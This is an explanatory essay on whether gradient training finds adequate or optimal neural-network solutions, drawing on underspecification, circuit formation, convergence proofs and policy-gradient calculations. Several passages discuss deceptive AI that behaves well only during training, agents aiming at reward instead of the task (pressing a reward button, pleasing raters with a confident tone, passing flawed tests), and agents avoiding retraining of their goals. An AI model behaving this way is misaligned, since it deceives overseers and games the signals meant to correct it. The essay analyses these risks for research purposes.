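# Do gradient-trained AI systems reach adequate or optimal solutions, and what does that mean for predicting their behaviour?

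## What "adequate" and "optimal" mean for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually have a computer set the weights. They choose a score that measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples, and the computer changes the weights a little at a time to lower that score. Nearly all current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are made with some version of this process.

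How good a trained network's solution is affects how well anyone can predict its behaviour. If there were only one best solution and training always found it, an analyst could work out what that solution does and expect the network to do the same, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. If training instead finds one of many solutions that are merely good enough, the analyst also has to know which one. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth, partly because "optimal" has at least four meanings in this debate, and a network can be optimal in one sense but far from optimal in another.

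### How training works and when it stops

Training lowers a score called the loss. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, the loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 0.01 if it was 99%. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to every weight and moving each weight a small step downhill. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the step as w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope and η for the step size.

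Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The slope is 2w, so each step multiplies the weight by 0.8 and the loss by 0.64. After ten steps the loss is about 0.012. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the formula doesn't specify a value at which training should stop.

The update formula has no stopping rule, so training usually ends when the budget runs out. Progress can stop sooner if the step size is too large. With η = 1 in the same example, the weight jumps back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, and the loss stays at 1. The shape of the loss can also stop progress. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². At a = b = 0 the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent doesn't move,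 although a = b = 1 would bring the loss to zero. This kind of point is called a saddle. Few runs start exactly on one, but if a run passes close to one, the loss can stay nearly flat for a long time before it drops again.

The training examples are a finite sample from a wider source, the training distribution. Developers keep some examples back and test the network on this held-out data to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the sample. Many also repeat the whole run, changing only the seed, which is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The order matters because, in practice, each training step uses only a small batch of examples.

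Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of input. Once in use, a system may be given different inputs, such as photographs from a new camera or data on patients from another hospital. This difference between training inputs and inputs in use is called distribution shift.

### Four senses of "optimal"

In the narrowest sense, a network is optimal if it reaches the lowest training loss, but such a network can still be useless. Levine recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks reached zero training error on randomly labelled data. With no pattern to learn, the networks must have memorised the examples, and they could only guess on new ones. Even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For a thousand points in twenty dimensions,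 that is 2,020 weights.

More often, people who call a network optimal mean that it is the best possible predictor on the training distribution, with the lowest average loss over everything the source could produce. That loss is usually above zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 70%, and its average loss is about 0.61. Levine similarly splits a language model's expected loss into the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove, and a remainder that training can shrink. The network with the lowest training loss can be quite different from the best predictor. For example, a network that memorises a thousand past flips of the coin can push its training loss far below 0.61 without predicting the next flip any better.

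The best predictor on a set of data can also be the wrong one to use in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photographs did not show, the ink carries some of that information, and the best predictor on those photographs has to use it. But the network will predict less well in a clinic that runs it before any doctor has marked the skin.

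In reinforcement learning, "optimal" has another sense. The network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it so that its actions receive more of a numerical reward. The optimal policy is the one that receives the most. A network that predicts well can easily be a poor policy. For example, a network trained to predict the moves of mediocre chess players predicts best when it reproduces their blunders, but it would lose games by playing those moves.

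Finally, "optimal" sometimes describes what goes on inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense because it runs no search, even though a designer has optimised it to hold water in and it does so very well. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good behaviour alone is not enough to show that it is one. For example, a table that lists a sound move for every position in tic-tac-toe will never lose a game, and no policy can do better against a perfect opponent, but the table does no search.

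A network can also search for good plans but pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, in a training environment where every door is red. An agent that plans a route to the nearest red object earns full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may plan an excellent route to a chair instead of a door.

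*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training for maximum reward need not produce a network that searches for good actions, even though search is a very general way to find them. When a system has a fixed computing budget, search uses computation and memory that could have run a better policy directly, so the best program for that budget may be a loose collection of rules of thumb. The paper gives an argument for this, not measurements, and it leaves open whether networks optimise internally in some other way. But the argument does show that a network that earns the most reward doesn't necessarily search for the best action.

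### Satisficing, and why gradient descent does not do it

The obvious opposite of optimising is satisficing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines as going through the available options until one meets a threshold fixed in advance, called the aspiration level. The notion comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in a 1956 paper on rational choice that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". He was replying to economists of the 1950s, who modelled people as maximisers with full knowledge of their options.

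Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the idea to an article Simon published a year earlier and identify two elements, an aspiration level and a search. Someone looking for a house might want at least four rooms below a certain price. They view houses one after another and take the first that meets this standard. If none does for months, they lower the standard and keep looking.

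Discussions of AI often describe training as a search that stops at a good-enough solution. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a lay explanation on the blog Cold Takes, classes gradient descent as local search, which it describes as repeating small tweaks until the process "finds a pretty good model". That is a fair description of the outcome, but it suggests that gradient descent has a standard for when a model is good enough, which it does not. A house-hunter who has found four rooms at the right price stops looking, even with another month free, whereas gradient descent given another month of computing takes more steps. Even when a classifier already gets every training example right, the loss continues to fall as the probability of the right answer goes from 90% to 99%.

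A developer may well satisfice by releasing a model once it reaches 95% accuracy. Or she might set minimum standards for speed and false alarms and maximise accuracy within them, a mix of satisficing and optimising that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common in machine learning. Developers also use early stopping, which ends a run when the held-out score stops improving, whatever level it has reached. In each case the people and software around gradient descent set the standard, so "adequate" describes where a run happened to stop. Training with a larger budget may move past the same solution.

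### The near-optimal set

One part of Simon's idea does apply to networks. A fixed aspiration level defines a set of acceptable options, regardless of how one searches for them. The corresponding set for a network, called the near-optimal set, contains every setting of the weights whose loss is at most L* + ε, where L* is the best attainable loss and ε is a small margin.

The size of the near-optimal set depends on the shape of the loss as well as on the margin. Let two weights, a and b, each range from −1 to 1, and let the margin ε be 0.01. If the loss is a² + b², the near-optimal set is a small disc that covers about 0.8% of the square. If the loss is a²b², an example that Levine uses, the set is a thick cross along both axes and covers about 33%. This second loss arises when a network multiplies its input by a and then by b and should output zero. Every point in the cross gives an output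 close to zero, so about a third of all weight settings compute nearly the same function. A large near-optimal set therefore makes a network hard to predict only when the weight settings in it compute different functions.

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10, but x − y is 0 for the first pair and 8 for the second.

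They distinguish underspecification from cases like the surgical ink, where the training data reward the wrong feature and one would expect two runs of the same training to share the defect. Under underspecification, the data do not distinguish the right feature from the wrong one. A sound solution may be among the near-optimal ones, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Changing only the seed can then change behaviour under distribution shift, as *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes for fifty image classifiers.

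With these definitions, the question of whether training finds adequate or optimal solutions divides into three: how close training gets to L* (the size of ε), how differently the networks within that margin behave, and what determines which of them a particular run returns. A tiny ε is not enough to predict behaviour if the networks within the margin behave differently on new inputs, because it then matters how training selects among them. If they all behave much the same, even a large ε is harmless.

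### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts each episode somewhere in a corridor and succeeds if it reaches a coin before time runs out. In training, the coin is at the right end in 99.9% of episodes. The agent might learn the rule "go to the coin" or the rule "go right". Assume it can follow either rule without error.

The rules "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same walk and the same success in 999 of every 1,000 training episodes, so their success rates there can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. "Go to the coin" succeeds 100% of the time and "go right" at least 99.9%, possibly more because an agent walking right may bump into a misplaced coin on the way. Two rules can never differ in success rate by more than the share of episodes in which they act differently. That share is 0.1% in training, but it can be larger afterwards. If the agent is then used in corridors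 where the two rules disagree in half of the episodes, the gap can grow to 50 points, with "go to the coin" still at 100% and "go right" as low as 50%.

A held-out test does little to distinguish the two rules. In 1,000 fresh episodes from the training distribution, there is a 37% chance that every coin lies at the right end, in which case both rules score 100%. A longer test would in principle reveal the difference, but a real agent also fails for other reasons, such as running out of time. If those failures occur in 0.5% of episodes, they can easily hide a difference of 0.1 percentage points between the rules.

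Judged strictly by reward, "go to the coin" is the better policy in training whenever "go right" misses even one coin. With failure rate as the loss, "go right" is still near-optimal if ε is at least 0.001. If the coin were always at the right end, the two rules would tie, and we couldn't determine from even an optimal score which one the agent had learned. We also can't infer from either rule whether the agent searches, since a simple reflex could implement both.

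The score alone therefore does not determine behaviour or show which rule a network learns, and the arithmetic is no evidence that networks prefer the shortcut. If the coin is misplaced in one episode in a thousand, a million episodes include a thousand misplaced coins, which may or may not be enough to teach the difference. The network might also learn a third rule, such as "go right unless the coin is in view on the left". In a well-known experiment on the video game CoinRun, agents did learn to go right, but the coin was always in the same place during training. Levine lists a one-dimensional version of the task, with the coin's position randomised in a small fraction of episodes, as an open problem in mathematics. For linear policies, the input encoding determines which rule is learned, regardless of the initial weights. For nonlinear networks of finite width, even with two neurons in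 the hidden layer, nobody can yet calculate how often training ends at "go right".

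## The case that training settles on one of many adequate solutions

People who hold this view accept that gradient descent keeps lowering the loss until it stops making progress. But they argue that because each step changes the existing weights only slightly, training improves whatever partial solution came first and never compares it with a better one elsewhere. On their view, many other networks would have scored about as well as the one a run ends with. Some researchers also claim that training ought to aim for good-enough weights, which needs separate evidence.

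### Picking the lowest fruit first

The agent in the corridor has learned to go right and already succeeds almost every time. A few small changes to its weights could add an exception for when a coin is visible on the left. Switching to the rule "go to the coin" might require a new way of locating coins, and the agent could easily do worse until that worked. Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023), in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, expect training to refine an existing solution in this way because that is easier than overhauling it, even when the overhaul would produce something simpler. A "prior" here is a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

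The argument concerns circuits, groups of weights that together carry out one recognisable part of a computation. Suppose two algorithms reach the same loss. One consists of two circuits, each of which needs ten weights set correctly and lowers the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit that lowers the loss only once twenty weights are set correctly. If each weight has ten possible values, someone guessing at random needs about 10¹⁰ tries to find each small circuit and 10²⁰ to find the large one. Even if the single circuit needed only fifteen weights, it would take 10¹⁵ tries, so the guesser would usually find the two small circuits first, although they use more weights in total. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it has a similar difficulty, because no slope leads towards a circuit that lowers the loss only once it is complete.

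Vaintrob and Rimsky tested the idea on images that combined a handwritten digit with a background pattern, where both always indicated the same label from 0 to 9. Either was enough to determine the label, but the network learned to use both, at similar rates. They use a calculation to explain why a second circuit helps. Suppose each circuit assigns full probability to the correct label on 90% of the images and equal probability to all ten labels on the rest. Its average loss is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1% of images, and the combined loss is about 0.023. When they shifted the real network's weights to disable one circuit, its loss rose by roughly the same factor of ten.

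The researchers were surprised, because they had expected the second circuit to make no difference to the loss. Let a and b measure how far each circuit is from complete. If either circuit were enough by itself, the loss would be the cross-shaped a²b² again, and training would stop at whichever axis it reached first. Instead, they found sloping canyons, like those in the loss a²b² + 0.1(a² + b²). When the first circuit is complete (a = 0) and the second is not (b = 1), this loss is 0.1 and still falls as b shrinks. Training can therefore learn one circuit and then move gradually towards having both.

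In another small network, which did modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), circuits also formed in sequence. But two or three often appeared together, which Vaintrob and Rimsky concede would be unlikely in a purely greedy search. Neither experiment included a better solution that training missed. On the combined images, greedy search led to the best available solution, which uses both clues. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that networks build solutions piece by piece, but weaker evidence that they stop short of the best one.

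### Good solutions that are not the best

Piecemeal improvement could also get stuck at a bad critical point, a point where the slope is zero in every direction. Critical points include saddles and local minima. A local minimum has a lower loss than everything nearby, but its loss may be much higher than that of the best setting. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) prove in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* that, in a simplified case, training very probably avoids bad critical points.

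Their network takes a single number as input, passes it through one hidden layer of h neurons and returns a single number. It has to imitate an increasing function. With probability at least 1 − c/h^κ, the loss at every time t is at most

c/h^κ + C/t.

The theorem guarantees that suitable positive constants c and κ exist but doesn't give their values, and C depends on the run. The second term vanishes as training continues, but the first shrinks only if the network gets wider. If κ were ½, for example, a hundred times as many neurons would cut the first term by a factor of ten. One random starting point is enough, so the developer doesn't have to try many and keep the best.

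This setting is very different from real networks. Only the biases, the constants that determine where each neuron switches on, change during training. All the other weights keep their random starting values, which come from a special distribution. Training is also a continuous flow, which no computer can run, and it uses the exact distribution of inputs instead of a sample. Ibragimov and colleagues acknowledge these shortcomings and expect the restriction to biases to be extremely hard to remove. They argue that the simplified problem is still a fair test because it has many bad local minima to avoid. Their simulations with ordinary gradient descent on networks of up to three hidden layers suggested that training escapes the bad minima and ends very close to the global minimum without reaching it.

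The theorem only limits how bad the result can be, so it is compatible with training that reaches the optimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that training usually misses the optimum. The proof covers networks of ReLUs, a very common type of neuron that outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron's weighted input is negative whatever data the network receives, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the loss, so the slope is zero and the neuron keeps outputting zero throughout training.

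Such dead neurons can be common at the start. If a neuron computes wx + b for an input x between 0 and 1, and w and b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, it has a 37.5% chance of being dead. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen show that three dead neurons in the first hidden layer are enough to prevent training from reaching the lowest loss. A layer of twenty such neurons has at least three dead ones more than 99% of the time. As the first layer gets wider or the network gets deeper, the probability of missing the optimum approaches one. This holds for any step size and for many popular variants of gradient descent.

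The proof assumes that no setting of the weights fits the data perfectly. Large networks often can fit their data perfectly, and Ibragimov and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent very probably reaches a global minimum when neurons far outnumber examples. For those networks, the case for many adequate solutions has to rest on how many solutions tie for the lowest loss. The argument from dead neurons also weakens when each neuron has hundreds of inputs, because few neurons then start out dead over the whole range, and a network may have to be enormously wide before it is nearly certain to miss the minimum. Training can still succeed when it misses the minimum, and Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that, where their theorem applies, any success must come from reaching a loss slightly above the lowest one.

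A later result concerns the average loss over the whole data distribution, not only the training examples. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) prove that for any fully connected network whose activation function is flat over some interval, as ReLU is, there is some chance that a training run never approaches the optimum. They call this a rather weak conclusion, since the chance could be tiny. The chance approaches certainty only in very deep networks of limited width. The result also gives little support to the claim that training finds *adequate* solutions, because the proof relies on runs in which every neuron in a hidden layer is inactive, so the network gives the same output for every input.

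### Reward as reinforcement

The best-known version of this view for agents comes from the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. In 2022 he argued that we shouldn't expect a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning to seek reward for its own sake. An agent that did would reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

Turner starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest method of the kind he discusses, one step changes the weights by η × R × ∇log π, where η is the step size, R is the reward and π is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A positive reward therefore makes that action more likely in similar situations and strengthens the computations that produced it. If designers reward a cleaning robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations active when it succeeds are mostly about rubbish,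 bins and moving its arm, so training strengthens those. Training would strengthen a computation such as "do whatever brings reward" only if the robot already ran it and it helped produce the action.

Turner rejects the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward and should therefore eventually produce one that aims at reward. He argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that the same inference fails for evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

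An agent that aims at reward and one that aims at something that accompanies reward do equally well only while the two coincide perfectly. If a careless grader sometimes rewards work that merely looks finished, an agent that aims at the grader's approval can earn more reward than one that aims to finish the work. How much this matters depends on how often such cases come up in training and how strongly training responds to them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has challenged Turner on this point, arguing that training does favour policies that earn more reward.

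Theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each value using those of the states that can follow it. A large reward anywhere raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. In Turner's example, if a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, an agent following the table will travel to get it after enough updates.

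But an agent that learns from experience gets this kind of guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Suppose the cleaning robot could press its own reward button, and at the start of training it does so with a probability of one in a billion per episode. If that probability stays the same, there is a 99.9% chance that it never presses the button in a million episodes. In that case the button's reward can't change the robot's weights, however large the reward is.

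Turner also argues that a capable agent which already cares about clearing rubbish would avoid the button. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead, and that less rubbish would then end up in bins. This assumes that the agent comes to care about rubbish before it understands the button, so the outcome depends heavily on which comes first in training.

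Turner restricted the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, and in 2025 he acknowledged a gap in it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already perform computations about reward in the first episode, and reinforcement learning may strengthen them. He considers this an empirical question.

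### How low the loss has to go

Turner raised a related objection to some arguments that training will produce deceptive AI systems, networks that might behave well in training only to pass it and pursue other goals later. These arguments compare two imagined algorithms, a set of rules of thumb and a planner that reasons about its own training before each answer. They conclude that gradient descent will tend to produce the planner because it would get a lower loss. Turner replies that this follows only if training pushes the loss so low that rules of thumb no longer suffice, and he sees no good reason to assume that it does.

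He points to distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. The small network reaches a substantially lower loss this way than a network of the same size trained directly on the data until it stops improving. So there were better weights that direct training didn't find. His other example, early stopping, is less persuasive. It shows that developers don't minimise the training loss, but when they stop, the network may be close to the best predictor that training could have found.

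Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on learned optimisation, replied that a network needn't think about training to do well in it, and that his argument doesn't require a perfect loss. He takes the performance expected of powerful future systems as given and asks which of the networks that perform that well would be easiest for training to reach. Turner doubts that anyone knows enough about how training trades off loss against its other biases to reason this way.

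### Settling on purpose

In *Simmering*, Babayan, Aliahmadi and van Anders (2024) think that training should settle for good-enough weights. They want to avoid overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training examples and then predicts new ones badly. Since the weights with the lowest training loss also fit the noise, they propose sampling from the weights around the minimum.

Their method, simmering, draws each weight setting with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the training loss and T is a "temperature" in the same units. At T = 0.05, a setting whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's is 37% as likely, and one whose loss is 0.5 higher is only about 0.005% as likely. But settings with a slightly higher loss usually far outnumber those with the lowest loss, so a typical draw has a loss somewhat above the minimum. For a single weight w with loss w², draws at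 the same temperature scatter around zero and have an average loss of 0.025.

To sample networks, Babayan and colleagues treat each weight as a moving particle. The slope of the loss pulls the particle downhill, while a simulated thermostat, a standard tool for modelling molecules, adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady. They collect many networks along the way and combine their predictions. The individual networks needn't be better than the optimised one.

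In the main test, they trained a network on noisy points from a sine curve with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, until it overfitted. They then raised the temperature in steps from 0 to 0.05. The average prediction of the networks sampled at 0.05 was almost indistinguishable from the true curve. The same treatment improved test performance for all the other overfitted networks they tried, which classified handwritten digits, particle collisions and iris species or predicted the fuel economy of cars. Simmering also avoided overfitting when they used it from the start, and the spread of the sampled predictions gave an estimate of their uncertainty.

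*Nature Communications* had published the work by February 2026, and Queen's University gives its title as *Sufficient is better than optimal for training neural networks*. In the university's announcement, which Education News Canada carries in *Neural Networks* (2026), Babayan says, "We realized that the problem was optimization."

The tests don't quite establish that. The retrofitting experiments compare simmering with networks that Adam had already overfitted, whereas most developers would have stopped training earlier. Averaging many networks also tends to improve predictions however the networks were produced, so some of the gain may not come from temperature. In the announcement, van Anders says that a diverse collection of networks beat both a non-diverse collection and a single network, which would answer part of this concern. The tasks are small, and the group recommends the method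 mainly where data are scarce, as in diagnosing rare diseases or detecting fraud. When there is enough data that training and held-out losses barely differ, there is less overfitting to remove.

Simmering is also awkward evidence for the claim that ordinary training settles for an adequate solution. Babayan and colleagues want to replace optimisation because they think it gets too close to the lowest training loss. Both claims can be true only if training gets close to the lowest training loss without finding the best predictor.

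### What the view predicts

If training settles on one of many adequate solutions, repeating it with a new random seed should often give a network that scores the same but works differently inside. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports this for networks trained on memory and decision tasks. Networks that work differently can still behave the same, as when two networks multiply by different methods but agree on every product. The prediction that matters for safety is that some of these networks will also disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

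The training objective should then be a poor guide to behaviour on such inputs. If designers rewarded a robot for clearing rubbish in rooms that contained only furniture and rubbish, it may have learned to pick up rubbish, small objects, or anything that isn't furniture, because all of these would have earned the same reward. Knowing the objective wouldn't tell us what the robot does in a house where toys lie on the floor. To predict that, an analyst would need to know which computations training strengthened, and therefore what the robot encountered in training and what it could already do at the time.

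If the view is right, early training should also have lasting effects. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that large circuits in the small networks they studied mostly survived to the end of training once formed, though they expect training to overwrite some old circuits when a network runs short of weights. If larger systems behave the same way, two runs on the same examples in different orders could reach different solutions, and further training on the full set wouldn't remove the difference. If longer training made such runs converge on the same behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs, that would be strong evidence against the view.

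## The case that training drives systems towards the optimum

People who expect training to approach the optimum agree that each step changes the existing weights only slightly, but they argue that many small steps in the same direction add up. If a better solution keeps getting a slightly stronger push than a worse one, it should eventually displace the worse one, whichever came first. An analyst could then predict how a thoroughly trained system behaves largely from its objective, without knowing much about its history.

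### Why the higher score should win

Paul Christiano defended this view in the comments on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose an agent understands the world well enough to predict how its graders will react. It will tend to earn more reward by doing whatever it expects them to reward than by trying to complete the task, because graders' rewards rarely match task completion exactly. Gradient descent adjusts the policy to earn more reward, so Christiano expects it to favour reasoning about what graders will reward over time. He thinks that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong prima facie reason to expect gradient descent to learn it, even though the irregular shape of the loss may complicate matters.

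Christiano agrees that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, and he grants that his argument isn't a theorem. But he objects that Turner hasn't identified anything that would stop gradient descent from finding this particular improvement. He asks why GPT-3, a language model from 2020, got beyond statistical associations between words to their meanings if training could only strengthen computations that a network already performs. Turner replied that predicting text is an easier case, because the data supply the right answer and the gradient points exactly towards it. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets no feedback on actions it never tries.

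They also disagree about evolution, which Turner had used as a counterexample. Christiano thinks people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. In his view, evolution hasn't finished, so it is poor evidence that selection fails to produce what it selects for.

### Small gaps that persist

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks incomplete exploration matters more than Christiano allows. If reward closely tracks success in an agent's first tasks, the agent may come to aim at success, reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that aims at success and later understands its own training may avoid situations where reward no longer tracks success, just as Turner expects the cleaning robot to avoid its reward button. Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, added that even an agent that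 avoids nothing on purpose may learn other goals before training converges, because it hasn't tried everything.

Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and so will seek it. That follows if the agent ranks its plans by the reward it predicts, but an agent that ranks them by values it learned earlier could foresee the reward and still decline it.

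Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an agent can plausibly avoid only some kinds of gap between reward and its own goal. It could keep away from a single button that hands out enormous reward, but would find it much harder to avoid small differences that turn up all the time. His example is an agent that learns from human feedback and can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Suppose raters give 0.02 points extra for a confident tone. On almost every question, an agent that aims at ratings would then earn slightly more reward than one that aims at correct answers, and the agent can't avoid this by being careful about what it explores.

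*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an agent that writes software and earns reward for passing tests. If some tests contain errors, an agent that aims to pass only the correct ones earns less than one that passes them all. A flawed reward therefore selects against the motives the designers intended, although the essay treats this as one influence among several.

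Byrnes accepted Finnveden's point only if other things are equal, and they may not be. Regularisation (terms that developers add to training to discourage some solutions) could favour one policy even if another has consistently earned slightly more reward. Whether it does depends on the size of the gap in reward and the strength of the regularisation.

### A learner inside the learner

Critics have also replied to Turner that a training method that uses no model of the environment can still produce a policy that builds one and works out how to earn reward. This is a case of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that learns while it runs.

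Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one pays more often. A network with no memory learns to pull left. If the payout rates then swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behaviour. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to adapt without further training if developers include past rewards in its input and train it through many swaps. Even with its weights frozen, it then pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap and changes over.

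The behaviour that training produces can amount to sound statistical reasoning. Suppose an agent has been pulling the better of two levers, which gives a reward 80% of the time, while the other gives one 20% of the time. A miss is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 999, five misses in a row raise them to 1,024 to 999, so an agent that maximises reward should change levers after the fifth miss. The trained network can behave as if it had a model of levers and swaps, even though the outer training method contains none.

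The example is good evidence that a simple training method can produce a sophisticated learner. It is weaker evidence that agents will pursue reward rather than the task. In the lever problem, earning reward is the whole task, so the two never conflict. Past rewards were also the network's only way to tell which lever was better. If a lamp lit up above the better lever, the network could learn to follow the lamp and ignore its past rewards. A fixed rule such as "switch after five misses" might also do nearly as well as statistical reasoning, and would take far less computation.

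### Two policies that differ by two hundredths

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how long a policy with slightly higher reward takes to become dominant. Suppose an agent picks one of two policies at the start of each episode. Policy A, "give the answer that the rater will score highest", receives a reward of 1.00. Policy B, "give the correct answer", receives 0.98. The agent initially picks A one time in a thousand, and the learning rate η is 1. Assume for now that each update uses the expected result over both choices instead of a sample of episodes.

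The agent stores a score for each policy and chooses between them using softmax, which makes each policy's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A's score minus B's therefore equals A's log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)). A starts with a probability of 0.001, so its log-odds start at ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.91. The two policies are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero.

Natural policy gradient can be used to update the scores. It corrects each step for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the update rule. With one decision per episode, each step multiplies a policy's probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If η is 1, each step multiplies the odds of A by e^(1.00 − 0.98), which adds 0.02 to the log-odds.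 A starts at log-odds of −6.91, so it reaches even odds after about 345 steps (6.91/0.02). After another 345, the agent picks A 99.9% of the time.

The plain version of policy gradient, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, changes each score by

η × probability × (reward − average reward).

If A has probability p, the average reward is 0.98 + 0.02p. A's reward exceeds this average by 0.02(1 − p), so A's score rises by 0.02p(1 − p). B's reward falls short of it by 0.02p, so B's score drops by the same amount as A's rises. The log-odds of A therefore rise by 0.04p(1 − p) per step. At p = 0.001 that is about 0.00004, one five-hundredth of the increase under natural policy gradient.

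The steps get bigger as p grows. If the odds against A are k to 1, then 1/(p(1 − p)) equals k + 2 + 1/k, and integrating this over the log-odds gives the total time. Starting from k to 1 against, A takes about 25 × (k − 1/k + 2 ln k) steps to reach even odds. For k = 999, that is about 25,300 steps. Nearly half of them pass before A's probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| A's starting probability | Steps to even odds, natural policy gradient | Steps to even odds, plain policy gradient |
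|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 330 |
| 1% | 230 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 345 | 25,300 |
| One in a million | 690 | 25 million |
| Zero | Never | Never |

A eventually wins in every row but the last, so the calculation supports Christiano's expectation about direction. But this can take a few hundred steps or many millions, depending on the algorithm and the starting point. The number of steps also depends on the size of the gap. The agent in the corridor gains at most 0.001 by going to the coin instead of going right. With that gap and a starting probability of 0.1%, the better rule would need about 6,900 steps under natural policy gradient and 506,000 under plain policy gradient.

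The stopping time can matter even more. After 20,000 steps of plain policy gradient, A's probability is still only 0.5%, and a developer might conclude that training had settled on B. After 30,000 steps, A's probability is above 99%. The developer would see little sign of this change in the average reward, which rises by less than 0.02 over the whole run.

If A's probability starts at exactly zero, neither method can raise it, because both updates multiply by its current value. A softmax never assigns zero, but an untrained network may contain nothing that resembles A. Training can then reach A only by assembling it from parts that each improve the score, and Vaintrob and Rimsky's argument about circuits is a reason to doubt that this always happens. A real network also stores its policies in shared weights, not as separate scores, so learning something else could raise or lower A's probability.

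Adding a third option can change the training time drastically. Mei and colleagues tried rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.4. When the options' starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after about 100 steps. When the best option instead started at 1% and the second best at 5%, training took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second best. The average reward at that second starting point is about 0.15, well below the reward of either good option. But the plain update multiplies each option's advantage over the average by its probability, so the second-best option's score rises more than four times as fast as the best option's at first. By the time the second-best option dominates, the best option's reward is only about 0.1 above the average, and its probability is still low.

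### Samples and penalties

Real training uses samples, and an agent that picks A one time in a thousand rarely finds out what A earns. If it tries one policy per step, it has a 71% chance of never trying A in the first 345 steps. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that the fast method, natural policy gradient, can fail altogether when it learns from samples. The proof uses three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all equally likely at the start. Like many practical methods, the version it studies subtracts a baseline from each reward. With the baseline that makes updates least noisy, there is some chance that the agent picks a worse option forever, because early luck raises that option's probability too quickly for the agent to keep trying the others. The agent is certain to find the best option with a different baseline that makes updates noisier.

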